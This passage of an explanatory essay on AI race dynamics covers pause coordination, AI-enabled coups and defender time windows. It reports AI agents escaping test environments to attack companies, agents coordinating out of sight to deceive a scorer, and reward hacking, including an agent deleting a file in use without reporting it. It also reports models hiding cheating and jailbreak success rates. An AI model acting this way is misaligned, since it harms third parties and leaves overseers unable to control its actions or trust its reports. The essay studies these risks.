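care = µ ÷ (e × n)

With more teams, each one is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless.

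A team that knows only its own skill x takes a level of care equal to x ÷ (e × (n − 1) + 1), so less skilled teams take more risk. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases, using the paper's formulas with e set to 0.5. A larger µ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
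|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams never lowers the risk when all skills are known or all are unknown. When teams know only their own skill, the effect depends on µ. At this level of enmity, five teams are more dangerous than two if µ is below about 3.8, and slightly safer above that. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and they are less likely to beat four other teams than one.

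Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's skill. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that encouraging teams to merge would be the most useful way to reduce their number. They also recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

### Spending a lead on caution

A real company with a lead can stop for a while, fix its model and still be in front when it starts again. It can also keep going and move some of its researchers and chips to safety work. If it would otherwise progress at the same speed as the follower, then

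months until the follower catches up = lead ÷ share of progress given up

| Lead | Complete pause | Half speed | 20 per cent slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |

If stopping reinforcement learning stopped all progress, a two-week halt like OpenAI's in July 2026 would use up about a quarter of a two-month lead. Two months would be enough for outside testers to examine a finished model, but not for a new training run of about three months. A company with a six-month lead could retrain the model and have about three months left for tests. But once it had used up that lead, it would have to build a new one before the next dangerous model.

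How long a leading company can slow down and stay ahead depends on its lead over its nearest competitor. Anthropic was about three months ahead of Moonshot AI in early December, but OpenAI and Google may have been much closer. A leading company that slowed down alone could therefore lose first place within weeks, even with most of the world's developers half a year or more behind.

Companies could avoid this by slowing down together. Pilz and colleagues expect a joint pause to work only while few companies have the dangerous ability, because the pause has to include every company that could otherwise catch up before it ends. Given how far apart the companies were in December, a three-month pause would need about four companies, a six-month pause about six, and a twelve-month pause at least nine and perhaps twenty. At least one of the four is Chinese, so even a three-month pause would need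 an agreement between companies in rival countries.

Leading companies have shown some interest in slowing down. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning after looking at what the training was teaching its models and called for all frontier companies to slow down.

### The danger of too much power in one place

Bostrom, who helped develop the race model, also gave reasons for wanting AI to spread. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he separated the problem of controlling an AI system from the political problem of ensuring that whoever controls it uses it for the common good. He argued that if developers publish their code and science, others can build similar systems at about the same time, so a small group is less likely to monopolise the technology.

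The same openness makes the race tighter. Bostrom pointed out that a leader with close competitors cannot pause, or use safety methods that make its system slower or less capable, without risking its lead. He concluded that openness about safety methods and goals was probably good, while openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities could make the race more dangerous.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined how AI could help a person or small group seize power. People who seize power have always needed the help of many others, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do this work would remove that protection. The paper describes three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly make AI systems loyal to one person, someone could build secret loyalties into the systems, or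 a few people could get sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

Having more capable companies helps most against sole access, but only if several are close to the leader. A developer a year behind might not be able to resist the leader. Competition does much less to stop a government from demanding loyal systems for its army, since the government can buy them from any of several suppliers. More companies could raise or lower the risk from secret loyalties, because each company's systems would control a smaller part of society but inspectors would have more systems to check.

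The number of developers is also a poor measure of how widely power is spread. The three leading companies are all American, and in June 2026 one order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its best models for customers worldwide. A hundred companies that one government controls would offer less protection against that government than two companies in different countries.

The Forethought paper recommends rules against helping anyone seize power, technical checks for secret loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the strongest abilities. None of these remedies requires more companies to train frontier models. Wider access could spread power without speeding up the race to build models, provided that neither the company nor the government could withdraw it at will.

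### How long defenders have

Some dangers arise when the access effect gives other people an ability that only the leaders had. The leaders usually discover the ability first, so governments and companies have time to prepare before followers reach it. A safety rule for the leaders can cover the most capable models during this time, but it will not stop the ability from spreading afterwards.

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders a head start, open-weight models were about half a year behind in hacking. Suppose that owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 45 days, an invented rate. Then

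share still vulnerable = 0.5^(days of warning ÷ 45)

After one month, 63 per cent of the computers would still be vulnerable, falling to 25 per cent after three months and 6 per cent after six. If followers were six months behind but the leader took two months to discover or report the problem, defenders would have only four months to respond, and 16 per cent of the computers would still be vulnerable when followers caught up. Pilz and colleagues therefore want leading developers to test their models thoroughly and share the results with governments.

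The leader can also use its better model for defence, and run more copies of it than an attacker can run of a weaker model. But some defences need access to sensitive networks or private messages, and a government may have to authorise that access. For other attacks, there may be no defence to find. Even a very good protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Governments might then do better to control laboratory equipment and screen orders for DNA.

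The leading companies are also not always the first to develop a dangerous ability. Most such abilities probably appear first in large general-purpose models, but Pilz and colleagues note that specialised biological models can be much smaller. They estimate that training an early version of DeepMind's AlphaFold took only 10^20 operations, which would cost about $220 at the rental prices used earlier. Limits on large training runs would not cover such a model, and its makers might have no lead over anyone else.

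A lag also gives no protection when the leader's own systems cause the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure test environments.

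Gundlach and Lynch, two of the researchers behind the "meek models" argument, call the period when large developers are still ahead a "governance window". Murray reports in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* that they want governments to use this window to set safety standards for data, algorithms and safeguards, because they expect limits on computing power to stop working as smaller models improve. A longer window would give defenders more time, but it would also prolong the period when nobody could match the leader.

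### How much the companies differ

The race model gives every team the same goals. In practice, AI models from different companies behave very differently in the same tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the job. Gray Swan ran each version of the test's 25 scenarios five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

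| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

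OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven best results. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But Google, one of the three companies competing for first place, has the worst result, though its Gemini 4 models did far better. Being close to the frontier does not guarantee a low rate of cheating, and one company can release both fairly reliable and very unreliable models.

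The margins of error are wide. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but the difference between them and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them.

The ranking also changes with the kind of danger. In tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the most resistant. In Gray Swan's tests on biological weapons, a single attempt got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9 per cent of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 77 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against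 Astra and a 96 per cent chance against Neon. Even a clear difference between companies may matter little to a persistent attacker, who can also choose the weakest model available.

Serious failures can still occur when average rates are low, because a company runs its agents many times. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 similar jobs is about 55 per cent. None of these figures measures the chance of a disaster.

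Models from leading companies cheated in other tests too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test of hacking tasks broke the rules, and that most did not admit it when asked. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the testers had not told any model to cheat. They used another AI model to look for rule-breaking, and it may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

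### What the race model gets wrong

Several of the model's assumptions do not fit this record. In the model, the race has one finish and the loser gets no second chance. So far, companies have overtaken each other repeatedly, so a company that takes an extra month over safety can still win the next round and has less reason to gamble. These assumptions would be more realistic if a short lead could become permanent, because every company near the front would then have more to lose by waiting.

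The model also allows only the winner to cause a disaster. In reality a follower's model can do harm as well, and so can the models of companies that are no longer trying to win. If each of n companies has an independent chance p of causing a serious accident in a year, then

chance of at least one accident = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If nine companies each have a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 9 per cent. A tenth equally careful company raises it to about 10 per cent, while a tenth company with a 20 per cent chance of failure raises it to about 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that one careless newcomer can matter more than the number of companies. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which real companies' failures are not, because many companies use the same methods or train on each other's answers.

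The assumption that care always slows a team down is also weak. In a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, a reader argued that developers need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. For example, an agent that reward hacks by faking its results is both dangerous and useless to the customer, so a company can gain sales by preventing this. The argument is much weaker for precautions against rare disasters or malicious customers, because ordinary buyers would hardly notice the difference.

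The low cheating rates at OpenAI and Anthropic do not by themselves disprove the model, because in it the most skilled teams take the most care when each team knows only its own skill. But each team in the model has a single level of care, which does not fit Google's cheating rates, which range from 8 to 63 per cent.

Companies' knowledge of one another falls between the model's cases. They can test competitors' public models but do not know exactly what competitors have in their laboratories. In the model, if companies know everything about one another and the lead is close to zero, the leader takes almost no care unless enmity is very low. OpenAI and Anthropic both partly paused risky training in 2026 despite having close rivals. They may dislike each other's success less than in the model's more dangerous cases, or they may fear lawsuits, new laws and the loss of staff, which the model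 leaves out.

Knowledge about rivals may also be less harmful than it is in the model. A public ranking lets companies see how close their rivals are, which in the model encourages them to take more risks. But it also lets customers and governments, which the model leaves out, see which companies are careless.

Its central prediction, that companies take less care when their lead is smaller, could still be right. OpenAI waited seven months to release GPT-4, which then led for a record time. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got Fable 5, a model in the same class, when competitors were much closer. Two cases from different companies are far too few to establish a trend, and the wait before release is only one sign of care. If companies reported when they finished each model, how long they tested it and what they changed as a result, researchers could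 check whether those efforts shrink as the nearest competitor catches up.
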